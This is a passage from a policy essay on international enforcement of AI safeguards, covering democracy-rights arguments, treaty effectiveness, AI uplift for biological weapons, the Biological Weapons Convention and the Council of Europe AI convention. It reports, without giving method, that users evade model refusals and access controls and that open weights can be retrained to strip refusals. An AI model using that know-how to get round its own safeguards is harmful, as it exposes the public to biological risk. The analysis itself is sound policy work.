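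An invented example shows how the condition works. Some states propose to inspect large data centres for AI models that could help people make pathogens. Without inspections, there is a 2 per cent chance over ten years that someone uses such a model to start a pandemic that kills 5 million people. Inspections would cut the chance to 1 per cent, preventing 50,000 deaths in expectation. They would also slow medical research, causing 10,000 deaths. A powerful member state might also use a false finding as a pretext for an attack, starting a war that kills 400,000 people.

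| Chance of abuse | Expected deaths from abuse | Total expected deaths from enforcement | Expected deaths prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | Enforce |
| 10% | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Break even |
| 15% | 60,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 | Do not enforce |

The answer therefore reverses when the chance of abuse is 10 per cent, though nothing about pathogens or AI has changed. It depends just as much on how well inspections work. If they cut the chance of a pandemic only to 1.5 per cent, they prevent 25,000 deaths, and even a 5 per cent chance of abuse is too high.

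Inspections could also pass the test without being the best choice, because the test compares them only with doing nothing. Suppose that a duty to report on large models would prevent 20,000 deaths, cause 4,000 and give nobody a pretext for war, a net saving of 16,000 lives. Inspections would do better than that only if the chance of abuse were below 6 per cent. Between 6 and 10 per cent, they would still pass the test, but states should choose reporting.

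The example is easier than most real cases because it involves only deaths. To apply the condition to a coup or to mass surveillance, someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as ten years of dictatorship, and people will reasonably disagree about that.

### Christiano's argument for a right to democracy

The two justifications overlap, because one can argue for a right from its effects, as Christiano (2011) does in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*. He also sees a case for democracy as a fundamental right, but leaves it out because he thinks it needs more controversial premises. His instrumental argument goes roughly as follows.

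1. People have some very urgent rights that hardly anyone disputes, such as rights against torture, arbitrary killing and arbitrary detention. Political scientists call these personal integrity rights.
2. Democracies normally protect these rights. Democracy here means a fairly minimal set of institutions, including regular elections with equal votes, competing parties, free speech and the rule of law.
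3. Other governments, including partial democracies, reliably fail to protect them.
4. Democracy causes the protection. A new democracy's record improves only after its institutions have had time to mature, which suggests that democracy comes first. There is also a plausible mechanism, since opponents of a democratic government can speak out against abuses and help to stop them.
5. People therefore have a right to democracy, because it plays a central part in protecting their other rights.

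The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes from comparing countries' scores on two scales. Polity IV rates how democratic a country is, and the Political Terror Scale rates how badly its government violates personal integrity rights. Hallal explains in *Some Problems with an Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* that more democratic countries tend to have fewer and milder violations, even after researchers account for other differences between countries.

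*Thinking Inside the Box* (Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, 2005), one of the studies behind this claim, is particularly relevant to enforcement. It used data from 1976 to 2001 to compare each country's institutions with its score on the terror scale five years later. The delay gave reforms time to work and made it easier to tell cause from effect. The study found that moving part of the way towards democracy did not improve respect for these rights. Only countries with the highest democracy scores did better, and many countries that researchers usually count as democracies scored lower. Competition between parties seemed to matter most, but it helped only once other reforms were in place. Elections without party competition and limits on the executive could make abuses worse.

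This is a problem for enforcing one safeguard at a time, because outsiders might pressure a dictator into holding an election and leave prisoners no safer. It also suggests that a president who keeps elections but uses AI to escape other limits could do a lot of damage. However, a pattern across countries is only indirect evidence of what happens when one country's democracy weakens.

Even if democracy has these effects, one might ask why it should be a right and not merely a good policy. Compare the right to a lawyer, which defendants have largely because courts convict more innocent people without one. A judge still may not refuse a lawyer to a particular defendant because the trial would probably go well anyway. The right is justified by what happens across many trials, so each defendant can claim it without proving that a lawyer will help. Christiano's right to democracy is justified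 in the same way, so citizens can demand elections without first showing that their present ruler is about to torture someone.

Critics have questioned whether democracy itself protects people. Peter (2015), in *A human right to democracy?*, asks whether the rule of law might protect them instead. If it does, outsiders who want to prevent abuses committed with AI should concentrate on independent courts and worry less about elections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that party competition made a difference of its own, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They also found that competition needs limits on the executive to be effective, so the institutions probably work together.

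Hallal objects that democracy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect these rights. The Netherlands has the highest possible Polity score, yet the Human Rights Committee found in *Van Alphen v. The Netherlands* that the country had arbitrarily detained a Dutch solicitor. Singapore is a non-democracy by its Polity score but scores well on the terror scale. Christiano accepts that there are exceptions and claims only that democracy protects these rights much more reliably than the alternatives.

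Hallal, following Matthew Lister, objects that if people have a right to the more reliable system, they would also seem to have a right to the most reliable version of democracy, and outsiders could then dictate a country's constitution in detail. This does not seem to follow, because people can have a right to adequate protection without having a right to the best available, just as a right to a fair trial is not a right to the best court in the world. Outsiders also could not identify the best constitution from the evidence, since Hallal reports that Australia and the United States both have the top Polity score.

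In later work, which Peter discusses, Christiano adds that a people may waive its right to democracy, which is how he reconciles that right with self-determination. But if a state uses AI to watch everyone, it would be hard to know whether its people had waived the right freely.

### Arneson's purely instrumental view

Richard Arneson goes further than Christiano in *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004), arguing that democracy has value only for its results and that we should prefer another system if it would bring society closer to justice. He rejects the common view that equal citizens deserve an equal say whatever the results, on the grounds that people differ in political skill and in how hard they try to work out what justice requires. According to the summary in *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, he therefore thinks any reason to give everyone a say must be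 instrumental, such as stopping corrupt elites from abusing their power.

In practice, Arneson and Christiano could support enforcing the same election rules against most of today's dictatorships. They would disagree about a dictatorship that governed better than a democracy would. Arneson would not object to it. Christiano also values democracy as a way of publicly treating people as equals, so he would think the dictatorship's subjects had lost something even if the police never hurt them.

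One advantage of Arneson's view for designing safeguards is that it gives no special status to elected bodies. If a court or an expert regulator were better than a parliament at stopping a government from misusing AI, he could recommend it without contradicting his view. The risk is that a ruler who wants to abolish elections can present the decision as a technical question about results, and will usually control the information about those results.

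### Whether treaties change what states do

Enforcement prevents harm only if it changes what states do. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022), Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tested whether treaties have this effect. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for their results to be combined in a meta-analysis. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team analysed 53 treaties.

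The original studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty, and compared six policy areas. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction.

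In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that outside trade and finance, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, but enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. The team defined these mechanisms as provisions under which a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. The team seems not to have gone looking for this result after the fact, because their research protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed enforcement mechanisms among the planned comparisons.

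The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies associated it with poorer human rights practices and even more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

The finding about enforcement has two limitations. States choose which treaties to join, and they probably accept penalties more readily for things they already intend to do, so an enforcement clause might be more a sign of willing members than a cause of good behaviour. A Z-statistic also measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, so these results cannot be used directly in the cost-benefit condition.

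Effects were largest when researchers measured from signing, much smaller when they measured from ratification, and absent when they measured from the treaty's entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the publicity and contacts around negotiations may matter more than the law. This is hard to reconcile with their finding about penalties, which usually become available only once a treaty is in force. Governments may change their behaviour early because they expect penalties later, but the team did not show this.

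Later work supports the result for trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the World Trade Organization and its predecessor increased trade on average. The argument over human rights treaties began before Hoffman's study and is not settled. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, used statistics and case studies to argue that ratification improves a country's practices on average, mainly because people inside the country can use the treaty to press their own government. Christopher Fariss argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017) that monitoring groups have become stricter over time, so a country could treat its people better and still get the same score. When Fariss allowed for this, countries that had ratified treaties had better records. Other political scientists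 deny that the standard has changed.

Fariss's point probably strengthens Christiano's evidence, since the Political Terror Scale draws on the same kind of monitoring reports. There were more democracies towards the end of the period that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied, when the monitors were harsher, so the scores may understate how much democracy helps.

These findings give some reason to favour AI agreements with specific penalties, and also ones with few members, since Hoffman's team found hints that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them. There is less reason to expect much from reporting duties alone, and the invented example may have overestimated the benefits of its reporting scheme. However, Simmons's work suggests that even a treaty without penalties can help where citizens have courts and newspapers through which to use it, but people lose both when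 power concentrates.

### Four difficulties

The most obvious problem is that the probabilities are guesses. There has never been an AI-assisted pandemic or a world body that inspects AI laboratories, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how likely such a pandemic is or how often such a body would go wrong. Governments may also skew their estimates to suit their plans. In 2003, the American and British governments justified invading Iraq largely by claiming that it had stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist.

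A partial reply is that a rough estimate is often enough. In the invented example, two people who put the chance of abuse at 2 and 8 per cent would still agree that inspections are better than nothing. If they put it at 2 and 30 per cent, the condition will not settle their argument, but they can still use it to see that they should work on making abuse less likely. Inspectors from several countries, published findings and powers that expire unless members renew them would all help, and would also make selective enforcement harder to hide. The estimates would still involve guesswork, but a mistake would do less harm.

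The argument can also fail to justify protecting people whose suffering affects nobody abroad. A small, isolated dictatorship might use AI to read its citizens' messages and jail its critics, yet export nothing dangerous and compete with no other state. Two of the three reasons for involving other states would not apply to it.

One can correctly reply that harm to citizens counts whether or not it crosses a border, so the instrumental argument does not have to ignore them. But the states that would pay for enforcement would get little in return, and they may give up as soon as the costs rise. Christiano's argument is somewhat stronger here. If democracy is a right, citizens do not have to show each time that helping them is worth the cost, though they would still need someone willing to help.

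A difficulty on the other side is that the same reasoning can justify very intrusive enforcement. If the pathogen in the earlier invented example would kill all eight billion people, cutting the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation. A war that was *certain* to kill 400,000 people would easily pass the test, as would many other measures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered having everyone wear a device that records them continuously, as one possible way to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation.

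Defenders of the instrumental argument can reply that this leaves out the danger that an authority able to watch everyone on earth might become a permanent dictatorship. If that would be even a tenth as bad as extinction (another invented number), a 10 per cent chance of it would cancel the entire benefit. This is a sensible correction, and it explains why someone who cares only about consequences might reject a world police force. But that conclusion depends on the numbers. Someone who thinks that states must never kill innocent people to reduce a small risk needs a limit that holds whatever the numbers are, which comes from an argument about rights.

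Finally, an efficient autocracy might pass the test. Suppose a ruler tortures nobody and uses AI to run hospitals honestly, keep crime low and answer complaints within a day. Outside enforcement would be expensive and might make things worse. Singapore scores well on the terror scale without being a full democracy, and AI could make such governments more common.

The usual reply is that the subjects are safe only as long as the ruler wants them to be. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy on similar grounds, as the system that a single person or group is least likely to capture. Hallal objects that a state that could violate rights is different from one that has done so. That is fair when we are judging a government's record, and it is a good reason not to punish Singapore for torture it has not committed. It is less convincing when we are choosing safeguards, because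 safeguards are meant to deal with things that have not happened yet.

AI probably strengthens the reply, because a cruel successor who did not need officials' cooperation could take over the whole system without persuading anyone. Still, a consistent instrumentalist has to admit that if an autocracy were safe for the long term, outsiders would have no reason to change it. Arneson would accept this, but people who find it unacceptable probably believe that citizens have a right to a say, whatever the results.

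### Where the two justifications disagree

Both justifications often support the same action. Someone planning to release a pathogen is about to violate people's right to life and cause enormous harm, so both support stopping that person. The justifications differ more on state abuses, and on who should respond and how.

| | Rights | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards to enforce first | Privacy rules, complaints bodies and courts, even where nobody abroad is at risk | Controls on the largest and least reversible dangers, such as pathogen design |
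| Preferred enforcer | A court or treaty body with legal authority over the accused state | Whoever can change the outcome with the least risk of abuse |
| Main remedy | Release, compensation and punishment for what has happened | Whatever makes further harm least likely |

The difference in safeguards is clearest for surveillance. If a government secretly reads a million people's messages and never acts on them, it has still violated each person's privacy. An instrumental argument has to cite a further harm, such as a later government using the messages to find its opponents, which may be quite likely. A safeguard that only prevented the messages from being used could satisfy that argument, but people with a right to privacy could still demand that the government stop reading them.

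Choosing who should enforce the rules is harder, because the instrumental and rights-based justifications can favour different enforcers. A few countries control most of the supply of advanced chips and could put pressure on an offender within weeks. Hoffman's results on small negotiating groups also favour enforcement by a group like this. On a rights-based view, it matters that the accused state has agreed to the rules and that the enforcers are subject to them as well. A broad treaty body meets these conditions better, but it may be slow or have no penalties to impose. Fairness also matters on the instrumental view, since a state that expects biased treatment has less reason to cooperate. But it matters there as a means to effective enforcement, so a large enough gain in safety would justify giving some of it up.

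The disagreement is sharpest over remedies. Haiti's military rulers gave up power in 1994 under a deal that included an amnesty, and their leader, Raoul Cédras, went into exile in Panama. Suppose a junta with an AI-run police force offered to leave on the same terms. If refusing meant war, the instrumental argument would probably favour accepting, unless the deal seemed likely to encourage other juntas. The junta's torture victims would still have a right to a remedy, and the Human Rights Committee has said that amnesties for torture are generally incompatible with a state's duty to investigate it.

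## AI-assisted biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention

The argument from consequences looks strongest for biological weapons. A contagious pathogen can cross borders and kill millions of people, and nobody can call it back. Governments also agree on the aim to an unusual degree, since nearly all of them have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975. But they have never agreed to inspections, and AI may now be helping more people make these weapons.

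### How much AI helps non-experts

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people can achieve with AI than with the internet alone. Early tests found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core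 tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the team calculated the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the team pooled all the tasks, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

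Experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. They forecast that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without. This overestimate is a reason to be careful with a survey reported by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. In that survey, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

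However, bad advice from the AI models seems to explain some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and AI conversations from one task, in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 had finished, which suggested that they lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method. The 12 who finished were 41 per cent of that group, which is quite good for beginners, although the people who chose correctly may have been more able. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

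AI already greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, 47 of whom had scientific or technical training. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. The sample was small, and participants knew which group they were in, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

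Trained researchers may also be a greater concern than beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more dangerous, which scientists sometimes do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic did not think an attack was imminent, but it concluded that researchers linked to hostile states routinely evade its access controls. Such researchers already have the practical skills that the novices in Hong's trial lacked.

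Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps a good deal with planning and design but much less with practical work, though that gap may be closing. This evidence justifies cheap precautions, but probably not precautions that are themselves dangerous.

### Safeguards that could be enforced

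There are four main candidates.

- Developers or outside evaluators can test a model before release to find out how much it helps with dangerous work. The EU's AI Act requires this of companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. In the United States, federal review was still voluntary in September 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens.
- Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and can monitor accounts for misuse. Anthropic did so in the five cases, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that it acted voluntarily. Refusals also have gaps, since 89.6 per cent of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.
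- Developers can protect a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without any monitoring. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.
- Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025.

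DNA screening has an advantage over the other safeguards because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the physical molecule. Chan and colleagues therefore regard synthesis as a critical control point. They also explain that AI weakens screening, which has relied largely on similarity to known threats, because AI can produce a different sequence with the same function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues found that screening software often missed proteins that AI had redesigned in this way. Updates fixed most but not all of the problem.

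All four safeguards impose duties on companies, but the relevant treaties bind states, so international enforcement would usually be indirect. Each state would promise to make its own companies test models or screen orders, and other states would hold it to that promise.

### What the Convention prohibits

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers pathogens designed with AI. Article III forbids states from helping others make such weapons, and Article IV requires each state to prevent their development on its territory.

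A state does not breach Article I merely by allowing a company to publish an AI model, because a model is not a biological agent or a means of delivery. It seems fair to read Article IV as obliging governments to regulate models that would help terrorists, but the parties have not agreed on what that would require.

The larger problem is that whether work breaks the ban depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine or to make a weapon, and much of the equipment is the same. For this reason, some experts increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention and then secretly broke it by running an enormous weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

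A state that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. It must submit all the evidence it can. The Council then decides whether to investigate, and the parties have promised to cooperate if it does. But a state may need an investigation to get the evidence that would persuade the Council to order one. Any permanent member can also veto an investigation.

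In 2022, Russia became the first state to use Article VI when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten Security Council members abstained. Most governments found the accusation unconvincing, so this may have been the right result. But a state with a sound complaint against a permanent member would have to use the same procedure.

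The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons without the Security Council's approval, if the country where it happened lets them in. This does not help to find a weapon before someone uses it.

### Why the 2001 protocol failed

From 1995, the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Convention. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, a new organisation would have made routine visits, and a state could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site.

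In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. Other governments also objected, particularly over export controls. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the American refusal was enough to stop them.

The American argument had some merit. Brief visits to declared sites would probably have missed a well-hidden programme, and more intrusive visits would have revealed more secrets. But the protocol would have been useful even without catching every cheat, because it would have forced a cheating state to hide its work away from declared facilities and keep its records consistent. That is more than the Convention requires today.

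Almost every state could accept the ban because it required little of states that did not want the weapons. Inspection burdens even honest states, especially those with large drug industries or military laboratories, so it is not so surprising that agreement on the ban never led to agreement on inspection.

### The American AI proposal and the working group

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after the American refusal in 2001. Fluegel, who notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant", argues that other governments should use the political opening even if the technical plan is thin.

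*A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) reports that the US government published no plan and that officials said nothing more in public until a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested at the event that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

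These uses might be worthwhile, but AI cannot analyse records that a state withholds, and a suspicious purchase may have an innocent explanation. Other governments would also have to trust whoever built the system. If an American company trained it, China and Russia could reasonably ask whether it had a secret loyalty.

The Convention's members have been discussing verification in a working group they set up in 2022. It covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and help for poorer countries, and decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations at the August 2026 session broadly supported the draft report, while Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the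 text, at least informally, but any of them could withdraw that agreement if the whole report failed.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. A similar dispute over access to advanced biological AI seems likely.

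The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a message to delegates that day, Guterres warned that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even a successful session would not put inspectors in place, because the draft proposes another working group to develop verification measures. The members will not hold their next review conference until 2027.

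### Chemical inspections and Resolution 1540

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a verification system, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Its members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from a permanent organisation visit them. A member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on that state's territory. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets but may not refuse entry. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so the inspection goes ahead if the council is deadlocked. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a deadlock in the UN Security Council prevents an investigation.

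No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, the strongest inspection power in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may worry that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. The treaty has still led to penalties without such an inspection. In Syria, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons relied on special investigative teams, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights after the investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

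Only some of this would work for biology. A chemical arsenal usually contains tonnes of material, whereas a laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Challenge inspections would be more useful against a large state programme, with its staff and production equipment, than against a few people in a rented laboratory.

Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) bars states from supporting individuals or private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against them, secure dangerous materials and control exports. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties.

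Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" to include technology that people could use to design or produce biological weapons, if a relevant treaty or national control list covers it. A government could therefore put certain AI models on its control list and treat their export as covered by the resolution. But no state has to list them, and the resolution does not mention AI or DNA screening. A committee reviews national reports and helps states comply, but it cannot inspect or penalize them. The Security Council could add a duty to screen DNA orders without negotiating a new treaty, though any permanent member could veto it.

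### Openly released models

Refusals, monitoring and weight protection only work while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run a private copy and retrain it to remove its refusals. Open release is common among specialised biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled tools in 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

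Leaving dangerous data out of training only partly solves the problem. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Such tools are also becoming easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now do some design work that previously required a specialist.

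Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the help people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result, so it is at most weak evidence of safety. Also, if each developer compares its model with the previous release, the available help can keep growing while every developer truthfully reports a small increase. An international rule would therefore also need a fixed limit.

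Other states could easily detect a forbidden release, but by then people would have made copies, and punishing the developer would not delete them. A treaty could therefore control open models only before publication, by requiring tests and blocking the release of models that exceed the limit. Some proposals go further and would ban the release of powerful models altogether. The treaty would also need to include every country with a capable developer. For models already public, screening DNA orders is the best remaining safeguard, because it works the same way whichever model the customer used.

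### What other states should be entitled to enforce

The possible victims live in every country, including those that had no influence over the model or the laboratory. Their deaths are already included in the instrumental argument, but their right to life also entitles them to reasonable precautions. A foreign government cannot dismiss that claim just by showing that its biotechnology industry benefits more people than it endangers.

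Domestic safeguards are not enough, because a country cannot stop a foreign company from publishing an AI model or make foreign suppliers screen their orders. A government that wants biological weapons is also unlikely to investigate itself.

Some safeguards are much easier to verify than others. Inspectors could place test orders with DNA suppliers and see whether they ask the right questions. Evaluators can test any published model, and private ones if the developer gives them access. It is harder to know whether a company has secured its model weights, and harder still to find out what a military laboratory intends to do with a virus.

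Enforcement is easiest to justify for DNA screening, because it is cheap, inspectors can check it, and it would stop some attackers who had never used AI. Its value therefore does not depend on settling the dispute over how much AI helps attackers. States should be entitled to demand reports and audits, and to refuse to trade in synthetic DNA and the machines that make it with countries that will not screen. Any trade ban should exempt medical supplies, since a badly designed one could delay vaccines and cause deaths. There is also a good case for testing powerful AI models before release, although evaluators have yet to agree on how much help to attackers is too much.

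The case for harsh action against a state suspected of running a secret programme is weaker. The invasion of Iraq showed why suspicion is a poor basis for war, since the suspected weapons stockpiles were never found. Challenge inspections would be reasonable if states had agreed to them in advance.

People who take the right to life equally seriously can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Every laboratory that studies dangerous viruses creates some danger for people abroad, but closing them all would leave everyone less prepared for natural epidemics. People could similarly disagree about whether to release an AI model that raised the annual chance of a pandemic by one in a million but also sped up vaccine research. Governments would have to agree on a limit on the risk, and people in countries without AI companies should have a say in setting it.

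## Surveillance and public oversight: the Council of Europe's AI convention and court

Mass surveillance mostly harms a government's own residents, whereas biological weapons threaten people everywhere. The case for outside action against surveillance therefore rests mainly on what a government owes its residents, so the argument from rights should be strongest here.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has two relevant treaties. Its new convention on AI deals with threats to privacy, courts and parliaments, but it sets up no court and has not yet entered into force. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights does not mention AI, but it lets people who have failed to get justice at home take their government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

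### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Article 5 requires each party to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. This is closer to a rule against power concentration than anything in the recent declarations on AI. However, it only requires parties to try, so a government that passed a suitable law and enforced it badly could argue that it had complied.

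Articles 14 and 15 protect people affected by AI systems. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. But Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them and its own legal system allows.

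Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body that oversees compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The state chooses this body, and no international inspector checks whether it is independent in practice. A president who has filled the courts with loyalists could presumably fill this body with them too.

The convention does not ban any use of AI. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore keep scanning every face in its capital if it considers this compatible with all three.

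The convention's largest gap is national security. Article 3 excludes national defence altogether and says that no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. This condition has some force, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, although intelligence agencies ran it. But states can still exempt these activities from the AI convention's own rules on records, complaints and oversight, which people need most when surveillance is secret. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* describes how the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists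 of members of national parliaments, tried to limit how far states could use national security to restrict the convention.

States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, they may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. A contractor that runs cameras for the police is covered either way, because it acts for a public authority. A state's choice between the two options could matter for a company that collects photographs of faces on its own initiative and later sells the police access to them.

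Enforcement consists almost entirely of reporting. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot inspect or fine anyone, and individuals cannot complain to it. The reports must cover what a state does about public authorities and companies under Article 3(1), so a state that relies on the national security exemption can probably leave out its most sensitive systems. States that disagree about the convention must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means "of their choice". Discouragingly, Poirier and Hoffman found that oversight and transparency provisions made no measurable difference outside trade and finance.

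The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report that the convention creates no new human rights, and that a state may comply by keeping existing laws or even by issuing non-binding guidance. Some governments could therefore ratify it and change very little. A weak text may have been necessary to get so many different states to agree, and the parties can add stricter agreements later.

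### Which states have joined

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Article 30 imposes a waiting period of at least three months, so if the last of these arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

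In a leaflet, the Council of Europe counts every G7 country among the convention's signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. Among Council members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. China took no part in the negotiations, and it could join only after the convention enters into force and all the parties agree to invite it.

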